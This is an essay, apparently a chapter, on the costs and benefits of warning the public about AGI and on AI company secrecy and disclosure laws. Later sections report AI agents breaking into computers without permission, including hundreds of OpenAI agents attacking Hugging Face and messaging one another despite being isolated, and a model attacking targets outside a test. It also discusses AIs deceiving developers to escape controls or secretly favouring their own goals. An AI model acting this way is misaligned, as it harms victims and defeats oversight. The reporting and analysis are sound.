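By 2010 nobody could have hidden the possibility of AGI. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Silence might still have avoided an attention hazard. Most people who had heard of thinking machines considered them about as realistic as time travel, and a persuasive warning has to convince people that AGI is feasible. Someone who has just accepted this, and that AGI would be the most powerful technology in history, may decide to prevent it or to start a company to build it.

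Yudkowsky's critics have two good examples. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile of him, says that in 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a London start-up, to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Thiel became its first major investor, and Google bought the company in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded work on the dangers of AI, was another early backer. But he explained in a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds of investment and ended up with about 1% of the company.

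The other example is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, has called Yudkowsky's influence critical to its founding and suggested him for a Nobel Peace Prize, according to DT Next. In February 2023 Altman also tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. The tweet was partly a jab at a critic, so "more than anyone else" should be discounted somewhat, but Altman knew his own reasons for starting OpenAI.

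Altman's emails from the time show how a warning could have this effect. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Someone who believes AGI is dangerous has a reason to stay away from it, but he has a reason to hurry if he also believes that it is inevitable and that he would be more careful than his rivals. The founders of Anthropic, who left OpenAI partly over safety, reasoned in much the same way in 2021.

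A warning about AGI can lead some people to build it even if it deters nearly everyone who hears it. As an invented example, suppose the warning reaches 1,000 people with the talent and connections to found an AI company, and each independently has a 0.3% chance of being inspired to do so. The chance that at least one founds a company is 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. On average, about three people would start companies, while the other 997 might become allies or lose interest. But a new company speeds up AGI only if it does something that nobody else would have done soon afterwards.

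It is hard to say what would have happened without the warnings. The DeepMind example is weaker than it looks, because introducing somebody to an investor isn't the same as warning the public. The founders already meant to build AGI, and one of them, Shane Legg, had finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008. Yudkowsky could have kept giving speeches about extinction without making the introduction. DeepMind might then have found its money elsewhere, but probably later.

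Much of the technical progress also had little to do with anyone's fear of AGI. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto showed how much large neural networks could do by training one to recognise photographs, using chips designed for video games. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Google and its competitors had commercial reasons to work on both image recognition and translation. Powerful language models would probably still have arrived if Yudkowsky had kept quiet. They might have come from different companies and some years later, though nobody has a good estimate of the delay.

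Silence would have had its own drawback, because most of the people who worked on alignment before 2015 came to it through Yudkowsky, Bostrom or their readers. Without the warnings, OpenAI might have been founded slightly later, with nobody working on how to control what it built. Some people in the field now believe it has advanced capabilities far more than alignment, the reverse of what it planned. Others reply that capabilities were much easier to advance, so even the best available strategy might have produced a poor ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress.

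The attention hazard also shrinks with time. In 2010 a single wealthy convert could change the field. By 2023 several companies were spending billions of dollars on AGI, and one more reader of Yudkowsky's could add very little, but the public had hardly heard the argument that AGI is dangerous. So someone could consistently believe that the early warnings were a mistake and that staying silent later would have been a worse mistake.

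### Yudkowsky takes the warning to the public

Yudkowsky's change of strategy began with despair. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new aim was "Death With Dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment. TIME (2023) reported that he had put the chance of human survival at 0% and that, despite the April Fools' Day date, he was not joking. A spokesperson told the magazine that MIRI doesn't match its employees' retirement savings because it expects AI to make ordinary retirement planning pointless. Like the death of the highest Keeper in dath ilan, this policy shows that the people involved mean what they say, but not that they are right.

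Yudkowsky also wrote in the announcement that people should be able to discuss their likely extinction openly, even if some who overheard them then did unhelpful things. One reader said the post had finally convinced him to work on alignment, but another expected it to demoralise people and harm some of them psychologically.

Since Yudkowsky no longer believed anyone could make AGI safe in time, he set out to persuade people not to build it. In February 2023 he went on the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless*, expecting to be ignored, but people listened. He later gave a TED talk and appeared on many other podcasts, including one hosted by the Republican congressman Dan Crenshaw. In March 2023 he wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, countries would track every advanced chip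 sold and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing.

He wrote in the article that he had some hope because of what friends had told him. When people outside the industry first heard that AGI might cause human extinction, they tended to answer that perhaps we shouldn't build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to persuade the industry. The difference between the two audiences weakens the case for silence. For most of those twenty years he had addressed technically minded people who were excited by AI, the group most likely to contain future founders. Most people outside that group are in no position to start an AI laboratory, but they can vote for politicians who would shut down the existing ones.

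In May 2023 the heads of the companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and many of the most cited researchers in the field. The executives had now publicly acknowledged the danger in general, though they might still hide the dangers of particular systems. The statement didn't ask anyone to stop building AI, and the executives who signed it kept building it.

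Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. DT Next describes it as a mass-market version of the case they had long been making to insiders. Yudkowsky said he would count the book a success only if it helped bring about an international treaty shutting AI down. When an interviewer asked whether he worried that followers might turn to violence, he replied that humanity was more likely to perish from doing too little than too much, and that it would be foolish to avoid discussing a threat to all life because somebody might twist the words. Yudkowsky has called for airstrikes on data centres, so he can't dismiss the risk of violence entirely, but he was asking governments to enforce a treaty, not inviting readers to act on their own.

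### Leahy, Soares and the people who preferred quiet

Many people who shared some of Yudkowsky's fears thought his approach was a bad one. They worked with officials and company managers, asked for modest rules, and avoided the word "extinction". In October 2023 Connor Leahy, by then the head of Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour attacked this strategy in the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. The two had spoken to people in AI safety, business and politics who privately wished that AGI development would stop but thought a halt was infeasible, so publicly supported only what seemed achievable. These people took care not to say anything literally false. Leahy and Alfour still called this lying, because it predictably left listeners with false beliefs.

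Keepers in Ozy Brennan's dath ilan story also mislead people with true statements. In practice, this habit can make a policy look less popular than it is. If 60 of 100 experts privately want a halt but only five admit it, a minister who consults all 100 will conclude that few of them want one. The 55 who kept quiet will then hear that the government isn't considering a halt, which will confirm their belief that asking for one would be naive.

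Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a reply of sorts a few days later. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. Since it wasn't, he supported "responsible scaling policies" as a compromise with people who saw less danger. Under such a policy, a company promises not to go beyond certain levels of capability until it has suitable safeguards. Karnofsky was married to the president of Anthropic, which had just adopted such a policy, so readers had some reason for caution. Still, his reply shows that a person can support a compromise while saying openly that he wants more. Leahy's charge applies to people who support the compromise without disclosing that they want more.

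It also doesn't apply to people who are less worried. The reporter who profiled Yudkowsky estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 10%, so he would be misleading his readers if he wrote that everybody was about to die. Listeners usually can't tell whether a measured statement comes from honest uncertainty or from tactics, so people who speak tactically make those who are honestly uncertain less believable.

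The other defence of quiet influence is that frightening language drives listeners away. By 2025 "doomer" had become an insult in Washington, and an official might well stop inviting an adviser who predicted the end of the world. Soares answered this argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a LessWrong post of June 2025 that urged people to say what they really believed about the danger, especially if they worked in policy. In his experience, listeners learn to find the idea shameful when the speaker sounds ashamed of it, and are more likely to respond seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious problem.

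Part of his evidence was that several prominent people, including Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had praised the book before publication. Their praise shows that a blunt warning doesn't repel every prominent person, but it doesn't show how well bluntness works on average, because people who disliked the manuscript could decline to comment.

There is some evidence on the other side. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't relate the scenario to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Most of them work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in finding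 out what works, but also in defending the approach they have chosen.

A campaigner who fears extinction can honestly follow their advice and talk about jobs if she is also worried about jobs. But if she thinks unemployment is trivial compared with extinction and never mentions extinction, she is doing what Leahy and Alfour complained about. She may also win the wrong policy, since retraining programmes would do nothing to prevent an unaligned AGI.

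### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

Another group of critics wanted less talk of extinction because they thought it drew attention away from existing problems, such as biased software and fake pornography. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people judge extreme risks, quotes the editorial's conclusion that such talk amounts to fearmongering and is "not constructive". The critics also suspected that AI companies liked the subject because it made their products sound powerful and distracted people from harms they were already causing.

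Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Two experiments took place in the United States and the third was split between the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they would all read alike. All participants then rated various risks.

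Reading about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause it. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first study, which is 7% of the scale's range, and by 0.25 in the third. But it did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. On the same kind of scale, their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third. The 0.12 increase could easily be chance once the researchers allowed for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. With that many, three or four would look significant at the usual threshold even if AI headlines had no effect.

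One result pointed towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, which just missed the usual threshold for significance after the same adjustment. The third study was larger and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, also consistent with chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms from AI were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them.

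These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses, but they don't measure the effect of years of such headlines. People who complain about distraction are also often worried about legislators, editors and funders, who, unlike survey participants, have to divide limited time and money between the two kinds of risk. A parliamentary committee that spends the afternoon on extinction can't spend it on deepfakes. To study that trade-off, researchers would have to compare how governments and newspapers divided their time and money before and after 2023.

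### Do warned people panic?

Officials have often kept dangers quiet because they expected people to panic, but sociologists who study disasters have mostly found otherwise. Enrico Quarantelli, who began interviewing survivors around 1950, found that headlong flight was rare and tended to occur when people thought their way out was closing. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke summarized five decades of research on floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and other disasters, and reported that people rarely lose control. They are more likely to look for their families and help strangers, or to ignore the warning for too long.

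Warnings can still have larger effects than anyone intended. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people within fifteen miles left, according to later survey estimates. They left without much disorder, and leaving was a reasonable precaution given how confused the official statements were, though an official might call it panic because people did more than he had asked.

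Floods are a limited comparison for AGI because they are local and brief, and people can respond in obvious ways. No one can drive away from an unaligned superintelligence, and the warning may last for decades. Despair or boredom seems more likely than a stampede, and disaster research offers less evidence about those reactions.

Some of the risk is more like a bank run, which can happen without panic. Each customer who hears that the bank may fail sensibly withdraws his money before the others do, and together they ruin it. If two rival governments hear that AGI is near and will give its owner a decisive advantage, each may sensibly speed up for fear of the other, even if their citizens stay calm. This is the same attention hazard that worried people about Altman, at a much larger scale. It depends on which part of the warning the governments believe, because a government that thinks AGI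 would be powerful but controllable has reason to race, while one that thinks nobody could control it has reason to want a treaty.

### Text about dangerous AI as training data

In the last few years people have noticed that warnings can do harm in a way Bostrom's 2011 catalogue didn't anticipate. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, including novels, essays and research papers about AIs that deceive their makers. A model that learns from these how an AI is supposed to behave might behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If the effect were large, everyone who published a detailed account of AI treachery, including Yudkowsky, would be contributing to the problem.

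*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The team compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as the computer HAL 9000. The other two got the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

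The team then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned choice. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' instructions or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The team took that scenario from *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AGI might go wrong. Some scenarios matched the subjects of the artificial documents. Others came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents about them, to test whether the lessons carried over.

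| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most talk of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate by six points in scenarios that matched the documents and had no effect in the others. Each matching scenario had almost 2,800 such documents on average, so this was much closer to intensive training on the test scenarios than to reading a few pessimistic essays. Removing talk of AI had a larger effect, but the filter took out about 9% of the text, including villains and ordinary news about AI as well as warnings, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from people warning about AGI.

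Companies also train a model further before they release it, to make it helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this, the model that had read the extra stories of misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct if the model has seen it early in training. In other versions of the experiment, they added the documents only near the end of the first stage of training, and some of the harm lasted. The benefit of the stories about good AIs survived the further training well. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

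The models were far smaller than the ones companies sell, and they were tested only on choosing between two written answers. Choosing the honest option in a quiz doesn't show that a system would be honest when it could gain something by lying. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the team trained each version only once, and some of the smaller differences may be luck. The models also lacked the more elaborate safety training now common at leading companies. A larger model may learn more from text about AI, or better training might remove the effect.

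Even if the effect were serious, it would be a weak reason for people to keep quiet. Developers choose their training text, so they can leave the warnings out without asking anyone to stop writing them. They can also add better examples, which was far more effective than filtering in this experiment. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers doing something terrible and decides against it, so they discuss the danger openly.

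### The position in late 2026

The people building AI now advertise the possibility of AGI. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that we are "now, like, in the singularity", the moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours and change becomes too fast to follow. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) set this beside other events of that summer. Hassabis, who has said that we are in the foothills of the singularity, was giving up the daily running of DeepMind to concentrate on AGI's future. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company that aims eventually to automate machine learning research. Such remarks are strong evidence that nobody is keeping the possibility of AGI secret, though they are poor evidence that AGI is close, because executives have a commercial interest in making their products sound momentous.

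The argument over warnings has also shifted from whether AI could be catastrophic to how fast companies should develop it. A public letter in July 2026 was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase hardly anyone outside the industry would have understood a few years earlier. "Frontier" is the industry's word for its most advanced models.

Polls suggest that most Americans have heard at least part of the message. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, 95% had heard at least a little about AI and 47% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use. That October the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or at all, and only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.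 However, the institute chose the questions, and people readily give opinions on subjects they rarely think about. Neither poll measured how many Americans could explain why a machine might resist correction.

Dath ilan's Keepers acted before the public had thought of AGI, and they had a world government to help them. On Earth the idea has been in print for over seventy years. Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI systems every week, and anyone with a good computer can download one and examine it. To restore public ignorance, a government would have to collect those copies, along with Turing's lecture, the *Terminator* films and the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The staff of every AI company would still know what they were working on, and any serious attempt at suppression would convince people that the danger was real.

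Many people hear a warning and still don't believe it. A company that wants this can play down the danger in public or argue that its own safeguards deal with it. But well-known scientists publicly say the opposite, so the company is in a much weaker position than the Keepers.

The rest of the Keepers' plan also remains possible without secrecy. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to limit computing power, monitor data centres and hold AGI back for as long as alignment takes. Dath ilan does much the same without telling its citizens why. On Earth, Yudkowsky and Soares have to persuade people first, and in 2025 the reporter who profiled Yudkowsky thought they had essentially no chance of doing so.

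## What AI companies and governments keep from the public, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that former OpenAI employees were bound by an agreement never to criticise the company (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign it on leaving, or later broke it, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

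The ban on mentioning the agreement made it a deep secret. An outsider who noticed that a former safety researcher never criticized OpenAI might reasonably have taken this as mild evidence that the company was careful. Once people knew about the agreement, they could infer almost nothing from that silence.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him admitting that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so, which he said he hadn't known about but should have. Both statements may be true, but the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

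Within a week OpenAI began to release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company told them it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, describes how one former employee noticed a remaining restriction. OpenAI had freed them to criticise the company, but they were apparently still barred from acknowledging that the ban had ever existed, so they couldn't say it had ended. They spoke only after asking the company for permission and getting it.

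The "canaries" in the title refer to a way around such agreements, which is to ask everyone who has left to state that they are free to speak and see who doesn't answer. The employee's experience shows that this test can mislead, because someone who is free to criticise may still say nothing. Another former employee in the discussion had signed the same clause and assumed at the time that OpenAI couldn't mean it to cover true and reasonable criticism. Legal advice later suggested that the agreement was probably unenforceable, but such a clause can still silence people who are more cautious or can't afford a lawyer.

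Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 urging the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. A month later the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, concerned that the agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to the government. This was a more serious charge than stifling public criticism, because it is much harder for a company to justify keeping secrets from a regulator than from its rivals.

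### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories pointed out that AI companies have a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. Whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report something illegal, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

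The signatories asked the companies to accept four principles. Companies would not ban criticism about risk or punish it by withholding equity. They would set up a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

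These requests are narrower than a demand for openness. The signatories wanted to be able to disclose dangers and company conduct, but they accepted that a company may protect its methods and that employees should use the anonymous channel first once an adequate one exists.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The confidentiality agreements may explain this, but someone with only a vague grudge could also claim that they weren't allowed to say more. The letter is therefore better evidence that employees lacked a safe way to speak than that OpenAI had done anything in particular.

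### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, published the essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* the following year. He guessed that a leading company typically tells the public about a new capability three to nine months after first having it, and he expected this gap to grow as AGI came closer. A company's leaders would fear public backlash, competitors who might race to catch up, and a government that might shut them down. They would also find the secret easier to keep, because fewer people have to know about an AI that does much of the research itself.

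If only a few teams know about the system, perhaps a few dozen people will be responsible for working out whether it is aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials will decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo mentions the physicists who worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations and concluded that it wouldn't. He expects AGI projects to have arguments with equally high stakes but less calculation and more speculation.

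A small group might still get alignment right, so his argument depends on mistakes being both likely and hard to correct. He distinguishes ordinary alignment failures, which engineers notice and fix, from those that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. A single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its makers and already has wide access to their computers. He expects at least a few of these in a rushed and largely automated project.

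An invented example shows why the size of the group might matter. Suppose each person who examines a system independently has a 1% chance of spotting a hidden flaw. With 30 people, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. With 300 people, it is about 95%. Kokotajlo thinks openness would bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem. The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of openness, because people trained in the same field tend to miss the same things, and because the people in charge can ignore a correct warning.

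His other main concern is that whoever controls a secret superhuman AGI could use it to take over the government, even if the system is perfectly aligned with its makers. Less dramatically, Kokotajlo says the leaders may worry that they will end up on trial for earlier reckless decisions if they give up control, and may ask their AI how to avoid that.

He expects the White House to know about the project, but he doesn't find this reassuring. If the company didn't tell the president, a whistleblower could alarm him, and he might shut the project down. If the company tells him early, he is more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. The president also has a reason not to ask outside experts for a second opinion, since each of them could leak.

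Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out even if the American public didn't. He now wants company leaders to promise not to train AGI in secret. They would publish their best internal test results after passing agreed thresholds, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to their internal systems. They would also publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe they aren't endangering the public, and let their staff criticise it online without asking permission. He still wants the trained model kept out of terrorists' hands.

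Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception, covered the same subject in an April 2025 report on internal deployment. The report identified two main dangers. A company might use a misaligned system in its own AI research and lose control of it there, or a few people might gain unchecked power without anybody noticing. Most public scrutiny starts when a product goes on sale. A system used only inside the company has no customers to complain about it, and if it helps to design its successor, it may do its most important work before outsiders know it exists.

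### Racing, misuse and theft

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay mostly agreed with it, but some thought he had underestimated what his proposals would give away. American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. A rival that saw a company's internal scores, used its models and read its employees' posts would learn which research directions were working. It could use this knowledge to raise money and train its own models on those models' answers.

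Another reader replied that this explains why no company would disclose so much on its own, but that a rule binding all of them should be judged by its overall effect. That effect depends mainly on whether companies would spend more on safety if their rivals were further behind. If they wouldn't, a closer race does little harm. This reader also thought that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is going on, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype because there is no credible source. If so, secrecy hinders the public's response more than it hinders competitors.

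People also worried about misuse, since a model without its usual restrictions could help someone build a weapon. Ten thousand researchers are far fewer than the public, and the company could monitor them, for example by having people use AI to help check one in a thousand of their conversations. But companies generally haven't been willing to give academics such models, even on a small scale, which suggests that they rate the risk higher than Kokotajlo does or value the research less.

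The risk of theft depends on what people can steal. Someone who uses a model over the internet gets its answers but not its trained parameters. Kokotajlo argues that a safety case or a list of test scores would mostly give the Chinese government information that it already had from spying or that wouldn't help it go faster. This is plausible for a safety case but less convincing for test scores, because a high score shows that something is possible, and the history of fission suggests that knowing this can matter a great deal.

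The hardest objection for Kokotajlo is that publicity would leave power with the same few people. Somebody has to decide what goals to give a superhuman AGI, and eight billion people have no practical way to decide together. Kokotajlo concedes this, and claims only that more people would take part in the discussion beforehand and that an outright seizure of power would become less likely. These benefits are more modest than the safety benefit, but they may be enough to justify the drawbacks of publicity if outsiders can act on what they learn.

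### Dangerous models with restricted access

By 2026 the leading companies were no longer hiding that their systems were dangerous. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company didn't plan to offer it to the public. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and several dozen other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers got a similar model.

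OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model's cybersecurity risk had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. On 1 September it confirmed that the model had reached that level. Two days later it began a general rollout of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, with selected organisations getting it first. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

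| Audience | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The public | An account of what the model could do, but no access | The Critical rating, and a version that refuses advanced cyber requests |
| Selected users | The model, for finding and repairing flaws | The full cyber capabilities, for a small group of testers |
| Outside evaluators | METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, tested it in March, before the announcement | Britain's AI Security Institute tested it before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off |
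| Governments | Anthropic discussed its cyber abilities with American officials | The British government had its own institute's tests |

The companies disclosed what was possible and that it was dangerous but withheld the methods, as the American biosecurity board had initially advised for the bird flu papers. Their task was easier than the board's because a company can let someone use a model without explaining how it works, and can later withdraw access.

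Anthropic also found a partial answer to the complaint people once made about MIRI, that anyone can claim to have a secret too dangerous to publish. For some of the flaws it had not yet disclosed, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the string, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that the document existed in April. Outsiders have to wait until then for proof that the company didn't make up the flaw afterwards.

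Restricted release creates an attention hazard, because rivals learn what a model can do and therefore what to aim for. It also gives an advantage to the organizations the developer chooses to give access. A bank that can search its software for flaws with the best available model is safer than one that can't.

Ordinary users can also get outside test results only after they have started using a model. The AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that, in simulations with the safeguards off, the pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside the exercise without being asked to in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra to customers 25 days earlier. Their version had its safeguards on, so the result doesn't describe how it behaved, but it is relevant to whether OpenAI could rely on the model to stay within its instructions.

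### The incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got into computers without permission. In most cases, the public learned of it months later.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; full reports followed on 26 August | 3 days for the attack, 44 for the full reports |
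| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | 3 to 4 months from the earliest |
| Agent incident at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Google incident | May | Google confirmed it in September | 3 to 5 months |

Each delay consists of the time a company takes to notice what its system has done and the time it then takes to tell somebody. OpenAI's case is the clearest. It concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim, Hugging Face, had told the public. Investigation and writing took another 37 days, until OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published their reports. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in and that the agents,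 which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

In the other three cases, the dates alone don't show how much of the delay was late detection. If a company took 80 days to find out and then told the Australian government within a week, it needs to monitor its own systems better. A company that knew within a week and waited 80 days has an honesty problem and needs a legal deadline.

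Late detection also hurts the case made by Kokotajlo's opponents, because it weakens the assumption that the people inside a company at least know what is happening there. OpenAI took a week to notice that hundreds of its own agents were working together. Kokotajlo had worried that a small group might misjudge an AGI, but in this case the group didn't have the facts it needed to make a judgment.

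A company can reasonably delay publishing what it knows about an attack for some time. Other attackers could use the details if the victim hasn't yet repaired the flaw, and the company may also need time to be sure that its own system was responsible. Neither reason justifies keeping the news from the victim, who can't look for damage without knowing about the attack. The Australian government went twelve weeks without knowing.

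The table includes only incidents that became public. OpenAI's became public quickly because the target noticed it and said so. A break-in that neither side noticed would not appear in the table.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the oldest of the new American laws, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries partly address Apollo's concern, but they go to officials and not to the public.

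Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without names.

The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, if it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a website and hurts nobody may fall outside this definition, in which case a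 company could keep quiet about it for months without breaking this law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Developers have had to register with the state since November 2026. Illinois also has a measure for frontier developers, SB 315, so a company may have to deal with several states over a single incident.

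In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Most of the leading American developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day rule fits the events of 2026 much better than California's definition does. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act.

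All these deadlines start when the company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. They limit how long it can wait to report the incident but do little to make it detect incidents sooner. A company that watches its agents less closely will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

California also lets developers black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The missing part is therefore a shallow secret, which an official can later check. However, the company first decides which information is dangerous and which is only embarrassing.

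The whistleblower protection meets some of the requests in the 2024 letter. California forbids developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employees don't have to show that anyone broke the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the Act covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper.

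European rules are stronger on that last point because they can protect people, including former staff and contractors, who go public after official channels have failed or when the danger is imminent. But they apply only to breaches of the law, so California law would offer more help to an employee who thinks a legal training run might end in catastrophe.

New York's Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general employment law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

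### Evaluators, auditors and the Super Intelligence Force

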